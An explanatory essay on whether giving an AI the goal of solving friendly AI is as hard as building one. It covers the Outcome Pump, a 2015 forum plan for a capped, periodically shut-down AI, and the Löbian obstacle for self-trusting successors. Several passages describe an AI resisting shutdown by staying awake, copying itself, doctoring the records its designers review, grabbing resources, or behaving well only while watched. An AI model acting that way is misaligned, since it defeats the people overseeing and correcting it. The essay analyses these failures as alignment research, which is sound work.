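# Is giving an AI the goal "solve friendly AI" as hard as building a friendly AI?

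## What the question asks

A Friendly AI (FAI) is an artificial intelligence, possibly far more capable than people, whose goals make its actions good for people and keep them good as it improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a treatise for the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the term to every AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including far more advanced ones. He therefore ruled out designs that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since an AI that keeps improving will outgrow such designs.

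Nobody yet knows how to write down the goals a friendly AI would need. Designers might get around this by giving an AI the goal of finding out how to make a friendly AI, instead of telling it what is good for people. Someone replied in a 2015 forum exchange that this would save little work. The reasoning was that a friendly AI must keep its own later versions friendly, so its goals already include the problem of making a friendly AI, and whoever can state that problem precisely has done most of the work of building one. The comparison is vague, though, because "solve friendly AI" can mean several different jobs, and one goal can be "as hard as" another in one sense but not in others.

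### Goals, seeds and successors

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a terminal one. For example, a commuter wants the train to come because she wants to get home. "Solve friendly AI" is a terminal goal. The goal is to find out how to make a friendly AI, and it doesn't list the values such an AI should have. An AI with good values might do the same research, but it would do so for people's sake and stop if the research began to harm them. An AI with only the goal "solve friendly AI" has no reason to stop unless the goal's wording includes one.

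Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, expect advanced AIs to try to stay in existence, acquire resources and become more intelligent, because all three help with almost any terminal goal. Their example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about prime numbers. The machine isn't hostile to people, but it can use the resources they live on, and it can foresee that they will object. An AI with the goal of solving friendly AI could have the same reason to take resources, since its research would also need computers and electricity.

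Writers on the subject often describe an AI's goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent tries to make that number as high as it can. When it is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. The function also assigns numbers to outcomes the designers never considered, and if one of those numbers is high, the agent will steer towards that outcome.

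A seed AI is the first program in a self-improving system, and the only part that people write. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, credits the term to Yudkowsky and describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. A successor is any later AI that an AI builds, including a modified version of itself. According to an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a self-improving system of this kind must preserve its original goals as it modifies itself. In 2001, Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for the hard case, in which the seed AI reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, its friendliness has to survive drastic changes in its intelligence and outlook, and people must not make even one mistake they cannot undo.

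### Why a list of values is hard to write

The standard illustration is the Outcome Pump, a mindless device that Yudkowsky imagines in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, and the user can set a different probability of a reset for each outcome. With a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. If the user makes the chance of a reset fall as some quantity rises, the device delivers about as much of that quantity as it can, so in effect it maximises a utility function.

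The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her body with a photograph and sets the chance of a reset to decrease as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button and assigns a very low value to any future in which someone presses it, so a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

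Even with explosions ruled out, the user's mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. A human rescuer needs no instructions against either plan, because people don't think of plans they would reject at once. The original wish sounds safe for the same reason. The user also cares about more than her survival, including whether she is badly burned or terrified and whether the family dog or anyone else dies in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. He grants that a complete description of that morality has a finite length, but not that it is short.

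The story doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows only one hurried goal and its first patch failing. *Superintelligence 14*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, objects that the well-known failures come from a few people who spent a small part of their time on the problem, and that nobody has seen what a thousand researchers would produce in a decade. The general argument for pessimism is that value is fragile, meaning that a specification with a tiny error may be worth almost nothing, like a phone number with one wrong digit. How far this holds for values is controversial, as the notes acknowledge.

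Asking for distance when one means rescue is a specification error, in which the goal as written differs from the goal as meant. In an execution failure, an AI has the right goal but fails to achieve it. The pump can fail in this way too, since it breaks down if the user asks for something too improbable. It might have broken down even if the user had managed to describe a proper rescue.

### Handing the problem over

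Direct specification means writing the intended values into the AI, as with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Indirect specification, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, means writing a procedure or a pointer that the AI uses to find the intended values. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a friend's phone number can still write "the number listed under her name in this year's directory". The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In this procedure, the AI works out, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

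Part of the appeal of this approach is that it saves labour. *Superintelligence 14* describes it as "outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI". If the AI will be a better psychologist and philosopher than its designers, it seems perverse for them to finish the psychology and philosophy first.

The designers' own values may also be bad. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine that the ancient Greeks had faced the transition to machine control and had coded their values into the machines. By today's standards the result would have been a tragedy, most obviously because the Greeks accepted slavery. This would not have been a specification error, because the machines would have had exactly the goals their makers intended. A procedure for finding out what people would value if they were wiser allows for the possibility that the makers are wrong.

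Yudkowsky had made a related point about error in 2001. He distinguished getting an AI to decide a particular matter correctly from making an AI that can learn friendliness. He thought mistakes about particular matters would be small risks in an AI that could learn, since it could correct them. But he saw several obvious ways for the learning to go wrong unless the AI begins with some strong ideas about what to absorb and what to leave alone.

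So the designers still have to supply something, and people disagree about how much. Information about human values is one candidate. According to the reading-group notes, some researchers want other questions settled before anyone outsources the rest, including the AI's decision theory (the rules by which it chooses), its priors (the probabilities it starts from) and its attitude to infinite quantities. A commenter on the notes suggested defining friendly AI research as whatever part of the problem humans have to do themselves.

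Any version of the goal "solve friendly AI" also needs a test, stated in advance, for whether a proposed solution counts as one. Mathematicians have such a test for the Riemann hypothesis. They can say what a proof is without having one, and software can check a proof written out in full formal detail. A test for friendliness would have to distinguish a friendly design from one that only looks friendly to the person or system applying it.

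### Three jobs called "solving FAI"

The most modest job is to report a design to people, who then decide what to do. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something close to this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. He contrasted agents with tools. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it along with the reasoning behind it, as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought a sufficiently intelligent tool could help so much with making AI friendly that earlier theory on the subject would become irrelevant.

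A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no terminal goal, so it would report a design without having the goal "solve FAI". An AI would have that goal if its designers made "report a good design" a quantity for it to maximise by its own actions. Karnofsky guessed that a utility function that made an AI want to answer questions helpfully would probably be as hard to construct as friendliness.

A more ambitious AI would build and launch the friendly AI itself, so no person would check its idea of friendliness before it took effect. There would also be two systems to worry about, the builder and the friendly AI. A goal that mentions only the friendly AI doesn't specify what the builder may use up while building it, or what the builder does once it is running.

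The AI might instead turn itself into a friendly AI by rewriting its own goals. No separate builder AI would then be left over, but the AI would have to replace the goal that was driving it. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted an ideal friendly AI to do something similar by redesigning itself to match any better theory of friendliness that a later researcher published.

Designers might avoid the conversion altogether. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 14* pointed to a choice that Bostrom had put in a footnote. Designers can give an AI the goal of carrying out a procedure that finds people's values and then acting on them, or the goal of satisfying whatever values the procedure would yield. The commenter preferred the second goal, because the AI would then run the procedure only as a means to satisfying those values and could avoid doing harm while running it. Such an AI would not need to be converted.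 If its goal refers to the right values, it has the right terminal goal from the start and is only unsure what that goal requires.

### Three senses of "as hard as"

Read as a point of logic, the claim is that a full description of one goal must include a description of the other. This reading is the closest to the argument about successors. If being friendly includes making friendly successors, then a full description of a friendly AI includes the problem of making one. This shows only that the problem is no harder to describe than the friendly AI itself. To show that the two are equally hard to describe, one must also show that the problem cannot be stated without the rest of the description.

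Designers may care more about how much work they have left. Containment settles less of that question than it seems to, because a goal can refer to something without spelling it out. A pointer to a friend's entry in a phone directory picks out every digit of the number, but writing the pointer requires finding out much less than discovering the number does. Whether friendliness has anything like a directory is a separate question.

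The remaining sense of "as hard" concerns how much harm a mistake does. A goal can take far less work to write than a friendly AI takes to build and still be as dangerous to get wrong. Karnofsky imagined a team that believes its argument for friendliness is airtight and has had 100 highly intelligent people with relevant experience check it. He still put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI above 90%, though he admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. He thought, among other things, that the formal goal could fail to capture the designers' values, that the values could turn out to be catastrophic even if the goal captured them, or that an AI with a sound goal could have a flawed model of the world. How much harm any of these does depends partly on whether the AI launches its design or only reports it, because only a report gives people a chance to find the mistake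 before anything acts on it.

### Stating a goal and installing it

The Outcome Pump brings about whatever the user enters, so the user's only difficulty is stating the goal. Installing a goal in an AI also requires making the AI pursue it. Stating the goal correctly is not enough for that, even if the AI understands the statement. A person can understand what a stranger wants and have no wish to bring it about.

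Readers have often confused understanding human values with wanting to follow them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story of the burning building, saying it does not mean that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the story is about how complex those values are, which bears on what people would have to get a superintelligence to want. His 2001 treatise similarly distinguishes an AI that can learn friendliness from one that wants to, and treats only the wanting as a problem unique to friendly AI. Designers would have to install the goal "solve friendly AI" just as they would a list of values. An AI could know exactly what its designers meant by that goal, perhaps better than they did, and still pursue something else. A short goal might be easier to install than a long one, but not necessarily.

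Existing proposals depend on different parts of the question. For a seed AI that rewrites itself, the issues are containment and whether the AI can be sure of its successors. Substitute goals such as "stay confined" or "convince the researchers" depend on their success criteria, and an instruction to become friendly later depends on what exactly the AI is to turn itself into. For coherent extrapolated volition, or a goal that points to the conclusions of a person's long reflection, the issue is how much work the pointer leaves for the designers. The case for an AI that wants people to correct it rests on making mistakes less harmful. Language models that do alignment research mostly have the job of reporting. Their goals come from training rather than from a written utility function, so how those goals are installed matters at least as much as how the task is worded.

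## The 2015 exchange that set out the argument

On 14 April 2015 someone posted a plan on LessWrong for getting an AI to solve friendliness safely, and asked readers what was wrong with it. The poster couldn't find a fault in the plan, but took that as a sign of gaps in their own knowledge rather than a breakthrough. One of the post's 64 comments contained the argument about successors.

### A genius with a time limit

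The poster had been listening to a discussion of how hard it is to make a friendly AI. One person had suggested programming an AI to solve the problem instead, and another had objected that nobody would know what such an AI might do to achieve its goal. The poster agreed that even programming the goal would be a monumental task, but thought it would be easier than solving friendliness, and looked for ways to make the approach safer.

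In the plan, the AI is about as intelligent as a human genius. It might do quite a bit of damage if it went wrong, but a large, well-resourced group of intelligent people could stop it. To keep it at that level, the designers lock parts of its source code and limit its computing power. The poster acknowledged that a few people of roughly genius level were already working on friendliness and struggling. They replied that an AI would have fewer biases and could build up much more of the relevant expertise, as if Turing, von Neumann and Newton were a single researcher.

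After twenty years of work, even an AI no more intelligent than Newton might be so much more skilled than people that they would have little chance against it. So the designers put it to sleep after a few years at most and study what it achieved and where it failed. Then they start a fresh version with any corrections needed and tell it what the old one did. After some years of this, they should have a solution. They then build the friendly AI and wake the earlier versions, since there is no longer any point in killing them off. The poster meant this as a backup plan, for use only if it became clear that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it friendly.

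The time limit creates a problem when one version hands over to the next. If the new version can learn most of what the old one knew from an account of its work, it soon has the skill that made the old one dangerous. If it can't, each version starts nearly from scratch, and a problem that needs twenty years of continuous work may never be solved. This difficulty probably isn't fatal, because the designers could try to pass on the findings about friendliness and leave out anything that would help an AI in a fight, though they would have to be able to tell the two apart.

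### The reply

The argument about successors began with the poster's suggestion that sleep be part of the AI's terminal goal, alongside "solve FAI". The other user answered that anyone who knew how to encode "solve FAI" in a real AI's utility function would have no need to add a desire to sleep. The poster asked whether things could still go wrong even with the goal encoded. The other user agreed that something always could, but his main claim was that encoding "solve FAI" is essentially the same problem as encoding a friendly AI. He wrote that a friendly AI creates improved successors of itself rather than remaining fixed, so "solve FAI" is already part of its description.

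The poster took this to mean that if people know the definition of a friendly AI and can instruct a computer to design one, they have basically made one already, because a precise definition removes so much of the difficulty. The poster compared this to the question of whether people have free will, which becomes much simpler once someone defines free will. The replier agreed and added that the most likely path is a very indirect form of specification, based on learning from humans.

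With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is this:

1. A friendly AI improves itself, so being friendly includes making successors that are friendly.
2. Making friendly successors is the same problem as "solve FAI".
3. A full description of a friendly AI therefore includes "solve FAI".
4. Anyone who can state "solve FAI" precisely can also describe a friendly AI.
5. Anyone who can describe a friendly AI precisely has done most of the work of building one.
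6. So giving an AI the goal "solve FAI" is about as hard as building a friendly AI.

The replier asserted the first and third steps and agreed to something close to the fifth. He gave no argument for the fourth, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### What containment proves

If a friendly AI's description includes "solve FAI", then a friendly AI is at least as hard to describe as the problem of making one, and perhaps far harder, since its description may include much else. This agrees with what the poster had said from the start, that programming the goal would be easier than solving friendliness, so they could have accepted the point about successors and kept the plan.

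The point about successors also depends on defining "friendly AI" as an AI that improves itself. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, his answer to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky considers a smarter-than-human oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and whether people might build and run one that doesn't improve itself. He thinks this is unlikely but not impossible, and grants that its designers wouldn't have to solve the problems that come with self-modification, though they would still have to solve others. For instance, an oracle needs a predictive model of the world, and its designers need a way for it to find the "user" inside a model that it made itself.

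So keeping successors friendly is only part of the work, and building an AI could involve the rest of the work without that part. The poster's AI, which has parts of its code locked, is close to such a case. Its designers might avoid some of the problems of self-modification in the AI they build, but those problems would still arise for the friendly AI it has to design, which is supposed to keep improving.

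### Copying values and finding them

The second step treats two different tasks as one. When a friendly AI builds a successor, it already has the values that the successor should have, so it can compare any candidate's values with its own. Making friendly AIs is an instrumental goal for it, because it cares about people and an unfriendly successor would hurt them.

The AI in the poster's plan has making a friendly AI as its terminal goal, with no underlying good values to pass on. If it builds a successor with the same goal, that successor will also be an AI that aims to make a friendly AI. The meaning of "friendly" in that goal has to come from what the designers wrote.

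An AI that started out with a complete set of good values might have no idea how anyone could have discovered them, just as a locksmith can copy a key without knowing anything about the lock. Making a key from the lock alone takes other skills. The AI's description would include the problem of copying its values reliably, which is hard because it has to be sure of a successor more capable than itself. The description needn't include the problem the poster wanted to hand over, which was to find out what the values should be.

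The replier's remark about learning from humans partly fixes this problem. If a friendly AI is to learn its values from people, it doesn't start with all of them, and its description does include a way of finding them. The designers of either AI must then write a procedure for learning what people value, which makes the two goals much more alike, as the replier wanted. But this also suggests that neither goal is as hard as writing out a whole human morality, because the designers would only have to supply a method of learning and could leave the results to the AI.

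Similarly, suppose the designers could make an AI take an English instruction as they meant it and act on it. "Solve FAI" would then be a very short instruction, but so would "be friendly", and whatever made the AI follow one would presumably make it follow the other. Asking the AI to do the research would therefore be no easier to specify than asking it to be friendly. The designers might still prefer to ask for the research if the AI only reported its answer.

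### Easy to state and hard to do

The fourth step has an easy defence. Suppose the designers have an exact test that every friendly design passes and every other design fails. Then "the shortest program that passes the test" completely describes a friendly AI, at least if there are no ties for shortest. Anyone who can state the problem that precisely can write this description. But the description doesn't help anyone find the program, so it doesn't support the fifth step, the claim that a precise description is most of the work.

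Mathematics has plenty of descriptions like this. "The shortest valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis" describes exactly what mathematicians want, if a proof exists, but the phrase doesn't help them find it. The goal is easy to state because checking a proof doesn't take the ingenuity needed to find one.

AI theory has its own example in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The definition takes a few lines, but no computer can run it, so writing it did not remove the difficulty of building intelligent machines.

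The poster's comparison with free will supports the replier. Much of the dispute over free will is about what the words mean, so defining them may well settle most of it. Friendliness may or may not resemble free will in this way. If someone can write a short, exact test for friendliness, the difficult part is finding a design that passes, and the AI would do that. The poster would then be right that the goal is easier to write than the friendly AI is to build. If writing the test is the difficult part, the designers have to finish it before the AI can start, and the replier is right that they save little work.

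Even a perfect test would judge only the finished design and put no limit on what the AI did to produce it. This objection had come up in the discussion that prompted the poster. The designers could include limits on the AI's methods in the goal, but they would then have to specify which side effects matter to people, which brings back much of the original problem. Capping the AI's intelligence and working life is an attempt to avoid specifying those side effects.

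### Whether friendliness has a test

A formal proof that an AI is friendly would need a formal definition of friendliness. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification, but here it would have to state what is good for people, or a reliable way of finding out, and nobody can yet write such a specification.

A more familiar test is to run a candidate design and watch what it does. This would show the designers only how it acts while they can watch it and switch it off. An AI with a bad goal may have good reason to behave well under those conditions. Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive them may have a goal whose bad consequences appear only once it has more power.

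That leaves people's judgement, but the AI may disagree with it. In *Is designing “consider the designer’s ideals” in an AI difficult?*, a forum discussion, someone who had worked in software testing considers the suggestion that an AI could scan a person's brain and learn what he wants better than he knows it himself. Suppose the AI reports that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. Does the AI know him better than he knows himself, or does it have a bug? People can't learn anything surprising about their own values if they accept only the answers they already agree with, but they can't catch a fault if they defer to the AI whenever it surprises them.

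The problem is as bad for research as for values. A commenter in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies* asks how anyone could justifiably trust an AI's honest reports about alignment if humans can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. ("Alignment" is the more recent name for the problem of giving AIs the right goals.) That premise may be too pessimistic, because people often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. For example, most mathematicians who accept a famous proof could never have found it.

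The poster's last suggestion relies on this ability. They asked why the designers couldn't replace "encode an FAI" with "define an FAI" and keep all the restrictions. The AI would then write a definition for people to examine, without launching anything. This is probably the best version of the plan. People can reject a bad definition as soon as they find one monstrous consequence, so they have a partial test.

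They lack a way to tell whether any monstrous consequences remain. An AI searching for a definition people will accept may find a flawed one with well-hidden faults long before it finds a right one, especially if flawed ones are more common. This could happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A wrong definition that everyone believes is worse than none, because people would go on to build the AI it defines.

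Friendliness currently has nothing like a proof checker, and the replier's conclusion is stronger than his argument for it. "Solve FAI" is hard to write as a goal mostly because there is no test for a solution. That difficulty would remain even if a friendly AI never built a successor.

### Mistakes in the encoding

The poster worried that designers can never be quite sure an AI will pursue a terminal value in the way they want. The replier listed three things that could still go wrong: a hostile alien AI arrives the next day, a large asteroid hits, or a friendly AI tries in good faith but accidentally produces an unfriendly one. The first two have nothing to do with the AI's design, and the third is a failure of execution.

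None of these is what the poster was afraid of. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore quotes a definition of Yudkowsky's that comes closer. Yudkowsky calls it a technical failure when the code that sets the AI's motives runs as written but doesn't do what its writer thinks it does. This is a specification error, and it can cause harm without an accident.

The replier did answer the question as worded. The poster had asked what could go wrong "even if" the designers had figured out how to encode the goal, which rules out specification errors. But designers can never assume that. They can only believe that their code specifies what they mean, and Yudkowsky's definition describes people whose belief is false. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that programmers meet small versions of this problem all the time, when a system optimises its scoring function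 and does things they didn't want, and that many AI textbooks cover it in their first few pages.

Greater capability also affects the two kinds of failure differently. A more capable AI with the right goal should have fewer accidents. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* claims that if AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended drift in their descendants' values, even minimal goodwill towards humanity persists indefinitely. That is reassuring about execution failure, but the same competence would preserve a mistaken goal just as well, and the AI would be better at achieving it.

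Loosemore doubts that a very intelligent AI would make certain mistakes, such as trying to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. If a person proposed this, other people would take it as a sign of insanity, and he asks what "intelligence" can mean if the same proposal from an AI counts as superintelligent. His objection is stronger than usual here, because an AI that can do research on friendliness must understand a good deal about what people mean by it. But the AI could still pursue the goal as written, even if it understood that people meant something else.

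### What sleep adds

The replier's other remark about errors was more relevant. He said that if the encoding of "solve FAI" contains a dangerous mistake, it isn't clear what kind of safety a commitment to sleep provides.

The commitment to sleep after three years has some merit. Designers can specify three years on a clock much more easily than they can specify friendliness, so they might get that part right even if they get the rest wrong. An AI that really stopped after three years would have only that long to do harm. However, the commitment covers only one program. The AI could keep to it and still start a copy elsewhere, build a successor, or pay people to carry on its work before the three years were up.

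The AI's reasons for accepting sleep also depend on whether the designers got its goal right. If its goal really is that somebody solves friendliness, it loses little by sleeping, because a corrected version will carry on, perhaps with better results. It would probably accept sleep without a special clause, as the replier said. But if the designers got the goal wrong, correcting it will make the next version stop pursuing the mistaken goal, which is a very bad outcome by the standard of that goal. The AI therefore has the most reason to evade the clause in the case the clause is meant for, and it could do so by staying awake or by doctoring the record that the designers are going to study.

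Putting both aims into one utility function doesn't obviously help, since the AI will weigh one against the other. If sleep has too little weight, the AI will stay awake whenever it has enough to gain. With an enormous weight on sleep, the AI may care about little except making sure that it falls asleep on time and that nothing can interfere.

A forum proposal, *The AI Shutdown Problem Solution through Commitment to Archiving and Periodic Restoration*, aims to remove an AI's motive for resisting shutdown. People would publicly commit never to shut down any AI completely. Instead, they would archive it and run it less often, on smaller machines. If civilisation lasts for ever, the AI's total running time is infinite, so in theory archiving it doesn't change its expected utility. The poster's promise to wake the old versions is a similar idea.

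But an AI with a mistaken version of "solve FAI" doesn't want running time for its own sake. It would be restarted in a world that a friendly AI had already reshaped, and might never be able to achieve its goal. Under the proposal, time-sensitive tasks may be an exception, and this task is very time-sensitive because it has to succeed before somebody else's friendly AI does.

In the original plan, though, people put the AI to sleep regardless of its goal. That depends much less on encoding anything correctly, but it requires the AI to be too weak to prevent it, so most of the safety comes from the cap on intelligence. A sleep switch that people control would probably limit the damage from a mistaken goal, while writing sleep into the goal adds much less protection.

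### Learning from each version

The poster expected designers to see in each round where and how an AI had gone wrong, and to prevent it in the next. The replier agreed that complex AI would almost certainly come from this kind of repeated development, like other engineering. He contrasted this with the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in his view wanted to solve the whole safety issue in pure theory first. The institute's own account, *MIRI’s Approach*, is more modest. It says the institute can tackle only a portion of the challenge and therefore specialises. The institute does expect any highly reliable AI to need some components that people build from the ground up for safety and transparency, which is hard to do by trial and error alone.

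The replier worried that there might be little chance to iterate, because superintelligence might follow very soon after the first general-purpose AI, and the first system to get there could take over and prevent further experiments. Yudkowsky raises the same concern in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that science usually has unlimited time and unlimited retries. The Wright brothers, for example, could crash a glider and build another. His concern is with what people are not on course to solve by the first critical try, meaning the first one at which a failure is final.

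The poster's restrictions are a fairly good answer to this, though an incomplete one. A genius-level AI that people can stop is something like a glider, in that its designers can recover from a crash. But the replier argued that holding an AI back makes it more likely that some less careful group reaches superintelligence first. He would have preferred a design that was safe without constraints, if one exists. He called the tradeoffs complex and didn't claim to have settled the matter.

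Repetition also helps the designers fix only the mistakes they notice. If a version tries to escape or produces an absurd definition of friendliness, they can correct whatever caused it. But if it produces a plausible definition with a hidden fault, they may count the round as a success and pass the fault on to the next version as an established result. Errors may shrink or grow over a long series of AIs, but the designers have to recognise an error before they can correct it, so each round needs at least part of the missing test for friendliness.

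The last step of the plan also differs from the others. The poster says that after enough rounds "we just make an FAI". This final AI has no cap on its intelligence and no date on which it goes to sleep, while every earlier version had limits that kept its failures small. The designers would be judging an unrestricted AI by what they had learned from restricted ones, and they would have no second attempt if they judged wrongly.

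## Can an AI guarantee that its successors keep its goal?

The 2015 argument assumes that a friendly AI could make successors that are friendly too. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe an AI that could do this. A tiling agent can approve building successors similar to itself, which can approve similar successors in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. Such an agent has to trust reasoning of the same kind as its own, and a theorem of mathematical logic makes that surprisingly hard. This weakens the argument, because the difficulty is the same whether the AI's goal concerns people or paperclips.

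### Trusting a more intelligent successor

An AI can't vet a more intelligent successor by predicting everything it will do. If the AI could work out every action in advance, it wouldn't need the successor to choose them. The reference entry *Vingean reflection* compares this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers had it play Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and was good at it.

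Vingean reflection is reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict, especially one much like the reasoner's own. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares treat it as one part of making an "intelligence explosion" go well. The first AI's reasoning about its later versions has to be reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

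Researchers have mostly studied the problem with agents that act on proofs. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in *T* that the action achieves its goal *G*. Building a successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof in *T* that building this successor achieves *G*. The most natural successor also acts only on proofs in *T*.

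The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action achieves *G*.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever action the successor takes will achieve *G*.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's source code, without knowing which actions the successor will choose. The second line is the claim that *T* is sound. The agent's designers relied on the same claim when they decided that the agent was safe to run, which they could do because they already believed in *T*. The agent has only *T* to reason with, so it would need a proof in *T* that *T* is sound.

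*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a design with a somewhat weaker requirement. The agent has a default action and a clever component, not fully trusted, that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only with a valid proof that the suggested action has at least as high an expected utility as the default, so it doesn't need a proof that the action will succeed. The default can be to do nothing, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. But to approve a successor with the same design, the agent must still trust the proofs that the successor will accept.

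### Löb's theorem

Write *T* ⊢ φ for "*T* proves the statement φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed in the language of *T*, that *T* proves φ. To trust *T* about φ is to accept □φ → φ, meaning that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any theory that includes basic arithmetic and has proofs a computer can check:

If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

If a theory proves that it is reliable about some statement, then it already proves the statement. So it can't provide the general assurance the agent needs, which must cover statements the theory hasn't settled yet.

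The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* doesn't prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true, contradicting the new axiom. But if *T* doesn't prove φ, then "φ is false" can be added to *T* without contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

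Now let φ be "this action achieves *G*". If *T* proved its own reliability about every such statement, it would also prove that every action achieves *G*, so an agent relying on *T* would accept any action. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, *T* would prove that no possible action is worse than the new default.

A consistent and sensible *T* therefore can't prove the second line of the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't approve a successor that uses *T*, even when the change is obviously safe. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the agent leaves its own code unchanged, because in this model that also counts as choosing a successor. It also affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

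### Three generations

An agent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom "if *T*₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. Build *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, since each theory adds these axioms only for the theory below it.

An agent that reasons in *T*₂ can now approve a child that acts only on proofs in *T*₁. It confirms from the child's code that the child will act only on those proofs, then uses its extra axioms to conclude that what the child proves is true. In the same way, the child can approve a grandchild that acts on proofs in *T*₀, which is just ZFC. But the grandchild has no axiom from which to conclude that whatever ZFC proves is true, so it can't approve another agent that acts on ZFC proofs. It could still build machines simple enough to check in full detail, or agents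 that use theories weaker than ZFC, but the line of self-improving agents that began with *T*₂ ends with the grandchild.

Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with *T*₇ and can rewrite itself seven times. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ would only raise the limit to a thousand. The descendants may have faster hardware and better ways of searching for proofs, but each has to give up mathematical assumptions that its parent accepted, which is an odd restriction on an AI that is supposed to be improving. An AI that makes many small changes would also reach its limit quickly, even if none of them mattered.

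### The danger of too much trust

By Löb's theorem, adding an axiom that any successor using the same theory is trustworthy makes the theory inconsistent. The trouble doesn't depend on formal proofs, though. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate it with an agent whose goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. The agent can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will be in the same situation at the next step.

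The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, and nobody ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that its later self will be right, and so can't show that waiting is safe. The lack of self-trust that keeps it from approving harmless rewrites also keeps it from delaying forever, and any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

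The paradox applies to the goal "solve friendly AI" if the designers write it as "somebody solves friendliness eventually", which has the same form as the button goal. An AI that trusted its successors too easily could leave the problem to them forever. An AI that cared only that its successors remained provably friendly could fail in a related way. It might fill the future with machinery for checking proofs and never help the people it was supposed to be friendly to.

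### Leaving the countdown unspecified

Several researchers have looked for a form of trust that lasts longer than seven rewrites and doesn't lead to procrastination. One idea, parametric polymorphism, is to keep the countdown but leave its length unspecified. It came from Benya Fallenstein, according to documents from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research.

In one version, the theory contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. Its special axioms state that if κ is greater than zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Each agent acts only if it can prove that its action keeps the goal safe for κ steps. When it considers building a successor, it can infer that the successor's proofs hold for κ − 1 steps, and adding the present step gives κ. The successor can use the same theory and rule, so its mathematics is no weaker than the original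 agent's.

The axioms are safe to believe, which an outsider can check by starting from κ = 0, where they are trivially true. If the theory is reliable when κ is 0, its axioms are true when κ is 1, and so on for every whole number. The outsider can then conclude that the goal stays safe for any number of steps. The agent can't draw that conclusion about itself and gets only a guarantee for an unspecified number of steps. The method also suits goals of the form "nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps" better than goals that something good happens eventually.

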